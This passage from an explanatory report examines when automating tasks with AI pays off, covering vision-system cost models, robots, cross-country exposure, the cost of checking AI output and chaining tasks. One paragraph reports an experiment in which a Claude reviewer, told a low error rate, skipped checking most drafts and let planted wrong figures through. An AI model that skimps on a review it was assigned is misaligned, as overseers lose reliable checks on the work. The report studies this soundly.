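| | Simple task | Complex task |
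|---|---|---|
| Yearly cost of the system | $100,000 | $400,000 |
| r | 0.92 | 0.77 |
| Yearly saving for each worker | $2,208 | $1,848 |
| Workers needed | 46 | 217 |

The complex task needs nearly five times as many workers, mostly because its system costs four times as much. The lower r adds only about a fifth. At equal cost, the complex task would need 55 workers, compared with 46 for the other task. So a forecast that complex tasks will resist automation depends mainly on complex systems staying expensive.

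Low pay can work against the prediction. If the simple task belongs to a job that pays $40,000, the firm needs 91 workers instead of 46 to break even, and simple, repetitive work often pays less. Standardised tasks therefore need enough volume to make up for the lower pay, either within one large firm or through a system that many firms share.

Li and colleagues' cost estimates are much higher than those in the illustration. They put engineering at $2.14 million to build a system and $295,000 a year to maintain it, or about $770,000 a year over a five-year life. Counting only engineering, the simple task would need about 350 workers to break even. But these figures come from a single IBM project, adjusted for wage growth, that forecast time series and did not involve images. Svanberg and colleagues also considered a bare-bones system with free data and computing, at $165,000 to build and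 $122,840 a year to maintain, which would need about 72 workers. (Including employers' other costs, which both teams put at about 45% on top of pay, cuts these worker counts by roughly a third.) The break-even point therefore varies about fivefold depending on the engineering cost, which the model treats as the same for every task.

### Does human time follow entropy?

The formula for r assumes that people's working time is proportional to the uncertainty they have to remove. Li and colleagues base this assumption mainly on the Hick–Hyman law, which the psychologists William Hick and Ray Hyman established in the early 1950s. In their experiments, people responded to signals as fast as they could, and response time rose with the logarithm of the number of possible signals. Some of Hick's data came from an 1885 experiment, described in *Information Theory and Cognition*, in which people rested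 their fingers on ten keys and lifted the finger whose key matched the numeral they saw.

Psychologists have long disagreed about the law. *Information-Theoretic Neural Decoding Reproduces Several Laws of Human Behavior* recounts Donald Laming's objection that the theory behind entropy concerns coding long series of messages efficiently, which a person responding to one signal at a time cannot do. The objection applies more to the explanation than to the measured times.

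Practice is a more serious problem, because workers have done their tasks many times. *Speed/Accuracy Trade-Off between the Habitual and the Goal-Directed Processes* reports that some researchers found the number of choices makes no difference to how quickly well-trained people respond. *The contribution of stimulus frequency and recency to set-size effects* reports that others still found sizeable effects after 5,000 and even 15,000 trials. If experience does remove the effect, an expert who knows 500 species may name one almost as quickly as a screener passes a bag, and the model overstates how much time a shortlist saves.

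The straight line that the law describes also need not start at zero, so part of the time a task takes may remain however far AI narrows the options. Even when AI has reduced 500 species to five, the biologist still has to open the photograph and look at it. Those five are also likely to be the hardest to tell apart. In the earlier example r was 0.77, but the biologist would probably save less than 77% of the time. Full automation avoids this problem because nobody opens the photograph. If Li and colleagues had allowed for it, partial automation would look less attractive in their results, and complex tasks, which rely most on partial automation, would look harder to automate.

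### Can people take over where AI stops?

The model treats AI and labour as perfect substitutes, so a person can take over a half-finished decision exactly where the AI left it. *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026) tested something close to this assumption with 227 professional radiologists, who judged chest X-rays with and without AI predictions, and with and without the patient's clinical history. It compared each judgement with the combined opinion of five experienced specialists. The experiment studied AI assistance, not automation.

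The AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists, yet seeing its predictions did not improve their average quality. Confident predictions improved their readings, but uncertain ones made them worse. The radiologists gave the predictions too little weight and treated them as independent of their own reading, even though both came from the same image. The clinical history, which the AI did not have, did help them.

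Agarwal and colleagues calculated that most cases are best left either to a radiologist alone or to the AI alone, and few to a radiologist with AI help. This conflicts with the formula, in which the two share the uncertainty within each decision, but a firm can still automate part of the work by dividing the cases and letting AI settle the clear ones. The saving depends on how much the cases differ. If AI settles 70% of cases and the rest take people twice as long as the average case, the firm saves 40% of the labour, not 70%.

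### Fixed output and better-than-human quality

Li and colleagues also assume that a firm does the same amount of work after it adopts AI. *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis, 2026) follows a hospital system that introduced AI to detect blood clots in the lungs, using data on 117,063 scans and 389 radiologists. The AI moved scans with suspected clots to the top of the queue, but radiologists still made every diagnosis, so this too was AI use rather than automation.

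Total scans rose by 16%, and the number each radiologist read per month rose from 5.3 to 10.4. The average time from ordering a scan to diagnosis stayed at 3.6 hours, but that includes waiting, so we can't tell from it whether radiologists spent fewer minutes on each scan. The study also compares periods before and after the AI arrived, and the researchers have yet to separate the AI's effect from other changes at the hospital. Even so, the volume of work was clearly not fixed. If AI makes a task cheaper and the firm then does more of it, r may still be right for each unit of work, but total labour will fall by less than the model predicts.

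The model also includes no extra value for AI that outperforms people. Svanberg and colleagues argue that a human-level system will usually be worth building first, because a more accurate one costs so much more. They consider a less accurate system a poor replacement, since a worker who made that many mistakes would lose the job. When they assumed AI was worth twice as much as the worker it replaced, the share of pay for visual tasks that was worth automating rose only from 23% to 30%.

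The argument is reasonable for a firm that builds its own system and pays for every gain in accuracy. It is weaker for a firm that starts with a general-purpose AI model that already does the task well, because the developer has paid for that accuracy. Li and colleagues accept that such models are good enough for some tasks without further training. For those tasks, the firm no longer faces the rising cost of accuracy, only the cost of connecting the model to the work. Complexity should then matter less than it does in the cost model, though variable work is no easier to connect.

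### What the model does not measure

Even the two counts the model uses, of decisions and of possible answers, are uncertain. Svanberg and colleagues ran several pilot surveys of people who knew the tasks but could not get reliable answers, so they estimated complexity themselves. Li and colleagues asked GPT-4o for a minimum and a maximum. They gave it an example range of 20 to 500 species for identifying animals, and the 260 in their results is the midpoint. Going from 20 species to 500 raises entropy from 3.0 to 6.2 and reduces the labour a small system would save from over 80% to 35%.

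The model leaves out variability and tacit knowledge, both of which could make a real system more expensive. Varied inputs probably need more engineering, but the calibration uses the same engineering cost for every task. Work whose rules keep changing needs more frequent retraining, but in the calibration every system gets new data six times a year. A disputed invoice with four possible outcomes has an entropy of only 1.39, so it would count as an easy task in the model.

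Difficult work can even look easier to automate when the required accuracy is set by how well people do the work. Suppose the medium system is identifying one of 500 species. If biologists are right 95% of the time, r is about 0.78. If the photographs are so varied that biologists are right only 80% of the time, the required accuracy falls and r rises to about 0.90. A firm might well accept that lower standard, provided the AI's mistakes do no more harm than the biologists' did.

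## Estimates of which occupations are worth automating

Li and colleagues applied their cost model to the US economy to estimate how much work would be worth automating with computer vision. They used a list of 420 vision-dependent tasks in 263 occupations from Svanberg and colleagues' 2024 paper. The results are calculations of where automation would pay, and the inputs include no data on whether any firm has bought or built such a system.

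### Where the inputs come from

The pay and employment figures come from government statistics for 2024, and the firm sizes from statistics for 2022. The accuracy required for each task comes from the survey of 3,778 people, which the team ran in late 2023 through Prolific, an online platform that recruits research participants. Respondents needed two years' work experience and familiarity with the occupation, but they did not need to have worked in it. Each task has at least five answers and about ten on average, so the accuracy required for a zoologist's task may rest on a few people's guesses about how often zoologists make mistakes.

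Working time is harder to estimate. The survey asked people what share of their time they spend on each task, but Li and colleagues instead divided each occupation's time among its tasks according to O*NET's ratings of their importance. An important task may take up little time if it is rare. The method assigns each of the eight visual tasks of airport security screeners between 2.1% and 4.1% of working time, although screeners surely spend much longer on some than on others.

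### Security screeners and zoologists

The estimates by occupation assume that one system serves a whole industry group, such as scheduled air transportation in the US government's classification of industries. On that assumption, computer vision could take over 24% of work time for security screeners, 17% for gambling surveillance officers, 16% for orthodontists, 15% for cartographers, and 14% for lifeguards and ski patrollers. Some other occupations have visual tasks, but none worth automating.

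Li and colleagues use screeners and zoologists to illustrate the two ends of the prediction. The table lists four of the screeners' eight tasks and both of the zoologists'. Exposed time is the time that computer vision could in principle take over.

| Task | Separate decisions | Possible answers to each | Exposed share of work time | Share worth automating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Screeners: inspect carry-on bags by X-ray | 2 | 10 | 2.81% | 2.80%, nearly all fully |
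| Screeners: monitor the flow of passengers | 2 | 3 | 3.05% | 3.05%, all fully |
| Screeners: record information about bags that set off alarms | 13 | 3 | 2.79% | 2.79%, nearly all fully |
| Screeners: watch for dangerous people pictured at checkpoints | 2 | 1 | 3.21% | 3.21%, all fully |
| Screeners: all eight tasks | | | 24.38% | 24.07%, of which 23.77% fully |
| Zoologists: count or estimate plant and animal populations | 10 | 251 | 6.08% | 0.75%, all partly |
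| Zoologists: identify and classify animals | 1 | 260 | 7.13% | 5.13%, all partly |
| Zoologists: both tasks | | | 13.21% | 5.87%, all partly |

So 99% of the screeners' exposed time is worth automating, against 44% of the zoologists', and none of the zoologists' tasks is worth automating fully. (The text of the paper puts the zoologists' figure at 7% of work time, but the two tasks add up to 5.9%.)

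The two occupations also differ in scale, which complicates the comparison. Most US airport screeners work for one federal agency, the Transportation Security Administration, whereas zoologists are fewer and work for many kinds of employer. Even if identifying a species were as simple as clearing a bag, a system for zoologists would have a smaller wage bill to offset its cost.

The two zoology tasks make a better comparison, since the same people do both for the same pay. The number of possible answers is almost identical, yet 72% of the exposed time in identifying animals is worth automating, compared with only 12% in counting populations. The main difference is that identifying animals takes one decision and counting populations takes ten, and each decision needs its own system. Automation is expensive when a task combines many decisions with many possible answers to each, but many decisions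 alone don't rule it out. Recording information about suspicious bags takes 13 decisions with three possible answers each, and almost all of that task is still worth automating in the model.

The complexity scores can be rough. For example, the table lists only one possible answer for spotting a wanted person in a crowd, which gives the task an entropy of zero and therefore, by the paper's own measure, no uncertainty to remove. In practice, recognising the person is difficult, and a false match may lead to an innocent traveller being questioned.

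### How the results change with scale

The occupation figures depend heavily on who shares the system. Li and colleagues repeated the calculation under five assumptions about sharing, from a separate system for each occupation in each firm to one system for everyone in the country who does the task. They reported the results as a share of exposed pay, which is the pay for the part of the 420 tasks that computer vision could do.

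| Who shares one system | Share of exposed pay worth automating |
|---|---|
| One occupation within one firm | 10.8% |
| An industry group, such as scheduled air transportation | 96.7% |
| A subsector, such as air transportation | 98.3% |
| A sector, such as transportation and warehousing | 99.1% |
| The whole economy | 99.6% |

If each firm builds its own AI system, 2.4% of the work exposed to AI, measured by pay, is worth automating fully and another 8.4% partly. More than 99.99% of firms would automate nothing. The US has roughly six million firms with employees, so the whole 10.8% comes from at most about 600 firms, all presumably very large.

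Nearly all of the increase in the share of exposed pay worth automating comes from the first step, when one system serves an industry group instead of a single firm. Sharing the system more widely adds little to the total, but full automation replaces partial automation. With one system for the whole economy, 95.8% of exposed pay is worth automating fully and 3.8% partly.

Exposed work accounts for a small share of all pay. Even if systems were shared across the economy, work worth automating would make up less than 4% of US labour compensation. With separate systems, it would make up less than half a percent.

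### Why sharing favours tasks done alike

Li and colleagues expect early adoption to concentrate in large firms and standardised tasks, because a supplier can sell the same system only to firms that do a task in much the same way.

The hypothetical break-even example shows how much sharing a system can matter. Suppose a system costs $100,000 a year for a simple task and $400,000 a year for a complex one, and 100 firms each have ten people doing one of these tasks. Automation would save each firm about $22,000 a year on the simple task or $18,000 on the complex one, far too little to pay for either system alone. If all 100 firms shared the cost, each would pay $1,000 a year for the simple system or $4,000 for the complex one, well below the savings.

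Complexity matters a great deal to a firm acting alone but hardly matters when a hundred firms share the cost, because each firm's share is small even if the cost is four times as large.

If every firm does the task in its own way, and adapting the system costs $25,000 a year at each one, neither task is worth automating. Adding more firms wouldn't help, since each adds another $25,000 in costs. Once systems are shared, differences between firms are therefore a bigger obstacle than complexity. The calculation by Li and colleagues spreads development and training costs across all users and adds the cost of each user's computing, but it leaves out the cost of adaptation, the supplier's profit and the expense of selling to thousands of small firms.

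The assumption matters most at the largest scale, where every occupation with the same O*NET task statement can use the same system. "Inventory or estimate plant and wildlife populations" covers both counting seabirds on a cliff and estimating how much of a forest is oak. A system that did both would be a different and more expensive product than a system that did only one. Li and colleagues describe economy-wide sharing as an upper bound and industry-wide sharing as the realistic near-term case, but they note that suppliers of AI built for particular industries generally don't exist yet.

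### Does partial automation last?

The paper's main conclusion is that partial automation is often the cheapest arrangement in the long run, not just a stage on the way to full automation. The results support this for firms that build their own systems, where partial automation makes up 78% of everything worth automating. That share is 4% when one system serves the whole economy. If AI suppliers sell the same product to thousands of firms, as software suppliers have done, the model predicts that partial automation will mostly disappear from the tasks the product covers.

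When firms in an industry group share systems, even partial automation is close to full automation. Systems that partly automate a task take over 93.4% of its visual work on average, and nearly all take over at least 90%. A worker who does the remaining work, roughly 7%, is probably looking at the cases the system could not settle, which is a much smaller job than "collaboration" suggests.

Two arguments could support the conclusion that partial automation will survive. First, what the model calls full automation still leaves people the parts of a task that don't depend on sight. Second, sharing between firms may stay limited because firms work differently. The second argument is stronger, but it relies on variation between firms, which the model leaves out, whereas Li and colleagues attribute the survival of partial automation to the rising cost of accuracy.

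The same results weaken complexity, measured by the number of possible answers, as a predictor. If 99.6% of exposed pay is worth automating, complexity can't do much to distinguish the work AI will take over from the work it won't. It might still explain which tasks are automated first, while systems are expensive and few firms share them. Zoologists could also remain an exception without changing the national total, because the occupation is so small. For most visual work, though, the model in effect predicts that firms will automate simple and complex tasks alike, provided that different firms do those tasks in the same way.

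### The 2024 estimate

Svanberg and colleagues had estimated that 23% of the pay for visual tasks went to work that separate firms would find worth automating. Their model did not include partial automation. The newer model, which uses the same list of tasks, gives 2.4% for full automation and 10.8% in total.

Adding the option of partial automation can't explain much of the fall from 23% to 10.8%, because a project that was profitable before is still profitable when the firm has another choice. The option lowers the total only where a firm that would have automated fully now prefers to automate only in part. The inputs, such as the ratings of complexity, probably account for most of the difference. This gap between two papers by overlapping teams suggests that neither number deserves much weight on its own, although both papers found that most visual work was not worth automating for a firm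 acting alone.

The 2026 paper takes its costs for data, computing and engineers from the 2024 paper, so both describe a firm that hires a team to train its own vision system at prices from about 2023. Firms can now avoid many of these costs by using general-purpose models, so the firm-level figures are better treated as historical than current.

### Robots and the cost of hardware

Sharing development costs changes the results so much for software because software is cheap to copy. A warehouse that needs ten robots, however, has to buy all ten, and the design cost it shares with other buyers is only part of the price. Estimates for physical work therefore show what happens when each user bears most of the cost.

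*What work can robots do?* (2026), from the AI company Anthropic, scored US job tasks by how well existing robots can perform them. It counted any autonomous machine that senses and acts as a robot. Robots can do three quarters of physical tasks, which make up 34% of all working hours, but mostly in limited settings. They are cheaper than people for 0.3% of job tasks. Anthropic expects that share to reach 10% in 40 years if robot prices keep falling at their past rate.

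Robot prices have fallen by about 3% a year, according to *로봇, 육체 업무 74% 수행 가능⋯사람보다 싼 일은 0.3%에 그쳐* (최, 2026), a Korean news report on the study. At that rate, prices would fall by 20% in about seven years and by about 70% in forty. The 20% fall would raise the share of working hours in which robots are cheaper than people only to 0.8%. These projections assume that prices keep falling at the past rate, which comes mostly from years before modern AI could control a robot.

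### How far the setting explains the gap

Anthropic's researchers distinguished three kinds of setting, as 최 explains: places designed around robots, such as assembly lines; fairly orderly places, such as warehouses; and unpredictable places, such as roads. They counted a task as one that robots can do even if robots manage it only under favourable conditions, which accounts for part of the gap between three quarters and 0.3%. For example, tightening bolts counts if a robot can do it on an assembly line, although much of that work takes place under cars and behind boilers.

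Disordered workplaces can't be the only reason robots are competitive for just 0.3% of tasks. Manufacturing accounts for about 8% of US jobs, and factories are the most controlled workplaces, so robots would otherwise be competitive for a much larger share. Factories have already given machines the work that suits them best, and O*NET lists the tasks people still do, which may explain some of the gap. But Anthropic gives price as the main reason, with capabilities, regulation and people's preferences as further barriers.

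Two of the study's examples show that the setting and the price are connected. Robots can do 97% of the work of packers, and packing is among the few kinds of work where they are competitive. A robot with cameras and AI can weld, but a welder also moves large parts, climbs ladders and checks the quality of the work. 최 reports that automating all of this would cost about five times as much as a person. Welding itself is fairly standardised, but the cost of automating the job depends on its irregular parts. This supports the prediction about high-variability work more directly than the zoologist example does, because the obstacle is the variety of situations the machine must handle.

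Driving fits this pattern less well. Roads are among the most unpredictable workplaces, and the routine-task theory of 2003 held that computers of the day could not drive in cities. Anthropic now rates driving and warehouse work among the occupations most exposed to existing robots, and nursing and general repair as largely beyond them even in highly controlled conditions. Driving may be easier for robots because steering needs only a few movements, whereas nurses and repairers handle many different objects, and nurses also handle people.

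Anthropic also found that, over the past 50 years, wages and employment in jobs more exposed to robots fell further behind those in other jobs. This is consistent with robots replacing people, but workers in the exposed jobs are also more likely to be male, less educated and lower paid, and such workers faced other pressures over the same period, including competition from imports. Of the physical work still beyond robots at the start of a typical year, about 2% has come within their reach by its end. At that pace, they would take about 34 years to become able to do half of the physical work they can't do today.

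### The same task in different countries

The studies of vision and robots both use US pay and US workplaces. Garg, Crosta and Baier (2026) covered 124 countries in *Global Automation Atlas*. For each country, they had Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, a language model, judge whether current technology could take over part of each of 18,797 O*NET tasks with sufficient quality and reliability and at an acceptable cost. The results are closer to estimates of what is worth automating than most exposure scores are, and they cover ordinary software and robots as well as AI.

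Garg and colleagues rated tasks on four levels. At level 0, technology cannot realistically save labour, and at level 1 it may help but hardly reduces the work people do. At level 2 it can take over a meaningful share of the work while people remain central, and at level 3 it can take over a large share or nearly all of it. Only levels 2 and 3 count as exposed. By this standard, 3.3% of tasks are exposed in South Sudan and 61.6% in China.

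To isolate the effect of the country, Garg and colleagues compared each local judgement with the American one for the same task. The judgement changed from exposed to not exposed in 43.2% of cases in low-income countries and 6.7% in high-income countries. The correlation between a country's ranking of occupations and the US ranking is typically 0.95 in rich countries and 0.76 in poor ones, so a list of the most automatable American jobs is only a moderate guide for a poor country.

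Low pay explains part of this, because automating cheaper labour saves less. But pay can't explain everything, because China has the largest exposed share despite much lower wages than the US. Garg and colleagues found that national income and internet use were the best predictors of a country's exposed share. In the language model's explanations, machinery, digital records and connected systems made automation more feasible, while reliance on local knowledge and trusted relationships made it less so. For instance, matching invoices to orders is easy to automate where both are electronic, and much harder where invoices arrive on paper or orders are made by phone. The same task statement can therefore describe standardised work in one country and high-variability work in another.

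The reasons come from the same model that made the judgements, so they are hypotheses rather than independent evidence. A language model may also mark a task down simply because it associates a country with poverty. The tests against real data are more persuasive, though they mostly measure the use of technology rather than the replacement of labour. For countries left out of the fitting, the local scores predicted the sophistication of firms' technology better than fixed industry scores did in 11 of 12 cases, and they improved predictions of firms' AI use in 19 of 23. The link is very weak for single tasks, with a standardised association of about 0.02 between a task's score in a country and how much people there use Claude for it.

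In poor countries, the work that remains worth automating mostly follows explicit rules. Scripted software, such as programs that apply payroll rules, accounts for more than half of exposed tasks in low-income countries and about a quarter in high-income ones. Clerical support jobs are exposed even where few other jobs are. This fits the prediction, since standardised office work needs the least to make automation worthwhile, but ordinary software would do the automating in most of these cases. AI is central to about 35% of exposed tasks in the poorest countries and more than 70% in the richest. The agreement with the older theory is also weaker evidence than it might be, because the language model that made the judgements has probably learned from forty years of writing about routine work.

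## Exceptions and the cost of checking AI work

A firm that starts with a general-purpose language model avoids most of the building costs in the vision estimates. The same model can read an invoice, summarise a contract or draft a letter without training on the firm's own examples. An office with 30 disputes a month can use it as easily as one with 200,000 regular invoices. If each new task costs almost nothing to set up, standardisation should matter much less.

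Li and colleagues reply that many tasks still need more accuracy than such a model offers, so firms will have to pay for more data and training. A stronger reply is that some costs recur with every case, however cheap the system was. A person has to check the output and redo the work if it is wrong, and the firm pays for any unnoticed mistakes.

### What each case costs

Letting AI try a task first pays when

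c + p × h + q × L < h

Here h is the time a person needs to do the task alone, and c is the time needed to check the AI's output. The check finds a failure with probability p, and the person then has to do the task after all. An error gets past the check with probability q, and L is the harm from such an error, expressed as working time. People also make errors that nobody notices, so strictly q covers only the errors beyond those a person would have made alone.

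The first two terms match a formula in *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), which reports OpenAI's test of AI on professional work from 44 occupations. Lijo (2026) argues for the third in *Counting the Bandages*. A worker who skips the check looks faster, but whoever finds the mistake has to spend some of the time that was saved.

The following figures are invented and ignore undetected errors. Both invoices take a person ten minutes, so only the checking time and failure rate differ.

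| | Regular invoice | Disputed invoice |
|---|---|---|
| Time by hand (h) | 10 minutes | 10 minutes |
| Time to check the AI's output (c) | 1 minute | 6 minutes |
| Chance of failure (p) | 5% | 50% |
| Expected time with AI (c + p × h) | 1.5 minutes | 11 minutes |

AI saves 8.5 minutes on the regular invoice but adds one minute to the dispute, even though the system is free in both cases. AI would neither save nor add time on the dispute if the check took five minutes or the failure rate fell to 40%.

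Undetected errors can also turn the time saved on regular invoices into a net loss. If a wrong payment takes ten hours to correct, AI no longer saves time once the clerk misses errors in more than about 1.4% of invoices.

Task length also matters. If the dispute takes an hour by hand, AI cuts the expected time to 36 minutes (6 + 0.5 × 60) and is worth using. The condition therefore favours work that is slow to do and quick to check, whether or not it is standardised. Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, argue that this explains why the first popular AI products generated chat, images and short pieces of code, which people can check in seconds. They expect automation to depend on whether work can be measured rather than whether it is routine. Their argument is theoretical, and they do not measure checking time.

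But a person who checks every output is still doing part of the task, so the hour-long dispute is a case for using AI, or at most for partial automation.

### Why exceptions cost more

Irregular cases raise the failure rate because requests often leave out the information needed to settle them. Patwardhan and colleagues tested this by cutting their instructions to 42% of the original length, removing details such as where to find the data. OpenAI's GPT-5 did worse, mainly because it struggled to work out the context. Models did best on tasks that take a professional under two hours, and worse as tasks got longer.

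Irregular cases also take longer to check. For regular invoices, the clerk compares the same few figures each time. To check a proposed settlement of a disputed invoice, the clerk has to read the contract and phone the warehouse, which is most of the work of settling it.

Lijo's model of checking shows how the two effects combine. It assumes that a checker has the same chance of finding an error in each further minute of looking. The checking time with the lowest total cost is then

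k × ln(e / e₀), where e₀ = k / (L − R)

k is the average time needed to find an error, e is the AI's error rate, R is the time needed to repair an error and e₀ is the error rate below which checking isn't worthwhile. If k is 5 minutes, R is 10 minutes and L is ten hours, then e₀ is 0.85%. The best checking time is about 9 minutes when the AI is wrong in 5% of cases, and about 20 minutes when it is wrong in half of them.

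In this model the share of cases with an undetected error is also e₀, however often the AI is wrong, as long as checking is worthwhile at all. If errors in disputes take four times as long to find, e₀ rises to 3.4%, and the average time lost to undetected errors is 20 minutes per case instead of 5. So irregular work raises every term on the left of the condition, including the one that the invoice example left out. The assumption about searching suits open-ended work better than a short list of figures, which a patient checker can check completely.

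A few exceptions can also make the regular cases take longer. Suppose one invoice in ten is disputed. If the system can identify the disputed ones, the clerk handles those by hand and the average time is 2.35 minutes. If it can't, the clerk has to give every invoice the six-minute check, and the average rises to almost 7 minutes. This loses well over half of the time saved, even though nine invoices in ten are still regular.

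### How long checking takes in practice

Across 220 tasks, Patwardhan and colleagues found that professionals needed 404 minutes on average to do a task and 109 minutes to judge a finished result. GPT-5 took about four and a half minutes, and graders preferred its work to a professional's 39% of the time. If a professional checked every result and redid the other 61% from scratch, a task would take 360 minutes on average, only 1.12 times faster than working without AI. With the older GPT-4o, whose work graders preferred 12.5% of the time, the same process would take longer than working without AI.

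These results are from 2025, and models have improved since. But Artificial Analysis (2026) reported in September that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 69% on a test of business workflows and met every criterion on 31% of attempts in a test of reasoning over professional documents. Better models mainly reduce p. Lijo points out that even if all of GPT-5's results had been right, the 109 minutes of review would have limited the speedup to about 3.6 times.

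The calculation is too harsh in one respect, because a result can lose to a professional's and still be usable. When other experts reviewed GPT-5's losing results, they rated only about 29% as bad or catastrophic. By that standard, GPT-5 failed on at most 18% of tasks, and the work would be about 2.2 times faster. But the calculation leaves out the consequences of serious mistakes, such as a wrong diagnosis, and the experts rated about 3% of the losing results as catastrophic.

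### When a firm can stop checking

With full automation, nobody checks the output, so every failure goes undetected. For the regular invoice, with its 5% failure rate, skipping the check saves time only if a mistake takes less than 30 minutes to fix (1.5 minutes / 0.05). A wrong payment probably takes longer, so the clerk should keep checking until the failure rate falls.

The firm also has to know the failure rate. Lijo calculates that to be 95% confident that the rate is below 0.85%, a firm must check 352 cases of the same kind in a row without finding an error. An office with 200,000 invoices a month receives that many within an hour. An office with 30 disputes a month would need about a year, by which time its suppliers, its contracts and probably the AI model would have changed. Standardised work therefore keeps an advantage whatever a system costs to build, because a firm can prove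 that AI does the work reliably.

In Lijo's experiment, one Claude model reviewed short financial briefs drafted by another, and Lijo planted a wrong figure in 30% of the drafts. When the reviewer had the true error rate, it caught every error. When Lijo told it the rate was 3%, it checked nothing in 29 of 40 briefs, and a wrong figure got through in 22.5% of the 40. Without planted errors, the drafting model made no mistakes in 140 briefs, so reviewing its work on this very regular task was a waste of money.

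Using AI as the checker could reduce c, but people are still needed. In *FinancialAuditBench* (2026), a test on auditors' working papers, AI agents took a median of 7 to 12 minutes on work estimated to take auditors 2 to 12 hours, not counting senior review and corrections. When ten models reviewed completed papers, average scores improved, but errors remained and some papers got worse. Catalini and colleagues add that an AI checker may share the blind spots of the AI it checks.

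### Checking several steps at once

Instead of checking each task separately, a firm can hand AI several steps in a row and check only the final result. Demirer, Horton and colleagues (2026), in *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work*, call such a sequence a chain. Their example is a data scientist who asks AI to find the data, analyse it and draft a report, then reads only the report. In their terms, AI automates the first two steps, because nobody checks them, and assists with the third.

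If a chain fails, the worker tries again until it succeeds, so its expected cost is

time to check the last step / (s₁ × s₂ × … × sₙ)

where each s is AI's chance of getting one step right. A step that AI gets right only 30% of the time more than triples the cost of the whole chain. The firm will usually end the chain there, have a person do that step and start a new chain afterwards, with another check.

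Giving AI a step it often gets wrong can save time overall. In one of Demirer and colleagues' examples, a step that takes 25 minutes by hand, and on which AI is 95% reliable, comes just before a six-minute step on which AI is only 30% reliable. The workflow also has a third, easy step. Choosing the fastest method for each step separately takes 35.4 minutes in total. Handing all three steps to AI takes 15.6 minutes, because a single four-minute check at the end replaces the manual work.

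### The fragmentation index

Two workflows can have the same number of steps that suit AI and still gain very different amounts from it. Suppose an invoice goes through six steps, each taking three minutes by hand. AI reads, matches and codes the invoice correctly 95% of the time, but it can't confirm the delivery with the warehouse, agree the price with the supplier or authorise the payment. A check of the AI's work takes two minutes.

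| | Clustered | Dispersed |
|---|---|---|
| Order of steps (AI-suited steps in italics) | *Read, match, code*, confirm, agree, authorise | *Read*, confirm, *match*, agree, *code*, authorise |
| Checks needed per attempt | 1 | 3 |
| Expected time for the AI-suited steps | 2.3 minutes | 6.3 minutes |
| Expected time for the whole workflow | 11.3 minutes | 15.3 minutes |

Doing everything by hand takes 18 minutes, so AI saves about two and a half times as much in the clustered workflow.

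Demirer and colleagues' fragmentation index measures this difference. It is the expected cost of a simple plan made by someone who knows in advance which steps AI will get right first time. The planner puts each unbroken run of successes under one check, and uses the cheaper of AI and a person for every other step. If each check takes one unit of time and no step is quicker than that by hand, the index is

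Σ (1 − sᵢ) × min(tᵢ, 1/sᵢ) + Σ sᵢ − Σ sᵢ₋₁ × sᵢ

where tᵢ is the time step i takes by hand. Only the last sum depends on the order of the steps. It is largest, and the index therefore lowest, when reliable steps are next to each other. Converted into minutes, the index is 11.4 for the clustered workflow and 15.0 for the dispersed one, close to the true costs. Demirer and colleagues prove that under these conditions it always lies between a quarter of the lowest possible cost and one and a quarter times that cost.

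They also use a simpler version for real data, where success rates are unknown. It counts each run of neighbouring AI-suited steps as one task and divides the number of tasks by the number of steps. The clustered workflow scores 4/6, or 0.67, and the dispersed one scores 1.

### Chains in real work

To test the theory, Demirer and colleagues combined Eloundou and colleagues' exposure scores with records of what people use Claude for. These records cover use of any kind, so the results are about adoption rather than automation. They ran the tests on 872 O*NET occupations, whose tasks a language model put in order, and on 525 business processes, whose steps practitioners had already documented in order.

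In both sources, the steps people use AI for come in longer runs than chance would produce, though they average only 1.45 steps in the occupations and 1.16 in the business processes. Among similar tasks in different occupations, people were 4 to 6 percentage points more likely to use AI for a task if they used it for the one just before or after. Using AI for a task two places away made no difference after controlling for the type of occupation or task.

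The evidence on fragmentation is mixed. Among business processes with equal exposure to AI, a fragmentation index one standard deviation higher was associated with a share of steps done with AI about 0.3 standard deviations lower. Among occupations, the effect was close to zero and not significant. An earlier version of the paper reported a significant effect among occupations, but it controlled only for the most directly exposed tasks while its index counted a broader group. Its estimate therefore probably included some of the effect of exposure itself.

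Demirer and colleagues suggest that the business processes give the clearer result because their order is documented rather than guessed. That is plausible, but in these data the labels for exposure and AI use come from the most similar O*NET task, and only 4% of the steps count as done with AI. All these results are associations, so they don't show that rearranging a workflow would change how much AI people use.

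### Easy steps in an awkward order

If the theory is right, an occupation made up of easy steps can still be hard to automate. A hotel receptionist finds a booking, looks at a passport, assigns a room, hands over a key and records a payment. Software can handle the booking, the room and the payment, but looking at the passport and handing over the key need someone at the desk, who might as well do the rest. Exposure scores miss this because they add up tasks without regard to their order. Economists Luis Garicano, Jin Li and Yanhui Wu make the related point in their book *Messy Jobs*, quoted in Chicago Booth Review's *Why Hasn’t AI Broken the Job Market Yet?*, that the tasks in most jobs "must be performed together".

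The theory may also overstate the benefit of long chains, because it assumes that checking the last step catches any earlier mistake and takes no longer for a longer chain. A clerk who sees only the final accounting entry may not notice that AI misread the invoice three steps earlier, so q will probably rise with the length of the chain.

### Removing the exceptions

Firms can also change the work. A hotel can group the easy steps together by letting guests check in by phone before they arrive. An accounts office can refuse invoices without an order number, or pay small differences without querying them. At the median clerk's wage, ten minutes spent on a dispute costs about $4, so disputing a $3 difference loses money even if the firm wins. Such changes remove some of the high-variability work without AI having to get better at handling it.

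Redesigning work costs money once but benefits every later case, so it restores the advantage of large volumes that general-purpose models seemed to remove. The redesign may also happen suddenly. In one of Demirer and colleagues' examples, a firm uses AI for only one of two steps through a wide range of model improvement, then gives it both once the model's success rate on a standard step passes about 92%.

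There is little evidence on how often firms redesign work. The short runs in the data suggest that long chains are still rare, which Demirer and colleagues attribute to the early stage of adoption. They also cite an experiment by Kim and colleagues (2026), which gave startups the same AI tools and training and varied only what the founders learned about reorganising production around AI. Demirer and colleagues interpret it as evidence that new technology benefits firms mainly when they reorganise. Because the experiment taught founders to reorganise, it can't show how many firms would do so unprompted.

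## Experiments on common, rare and irregular cases

How much irregular cases cost a firm depends on how often AI gets them wrong. Researchers have measured this in customer service, consulting, recruitment and medicine by giving AI to some workers or cases and not to others. In most of these studies people still did the work, with advice from AI, so the results are about AI use rather than automation. The job interview experiment comes closest to automation because an AI system conducted the interviews.

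### Common and rare questions in customer support

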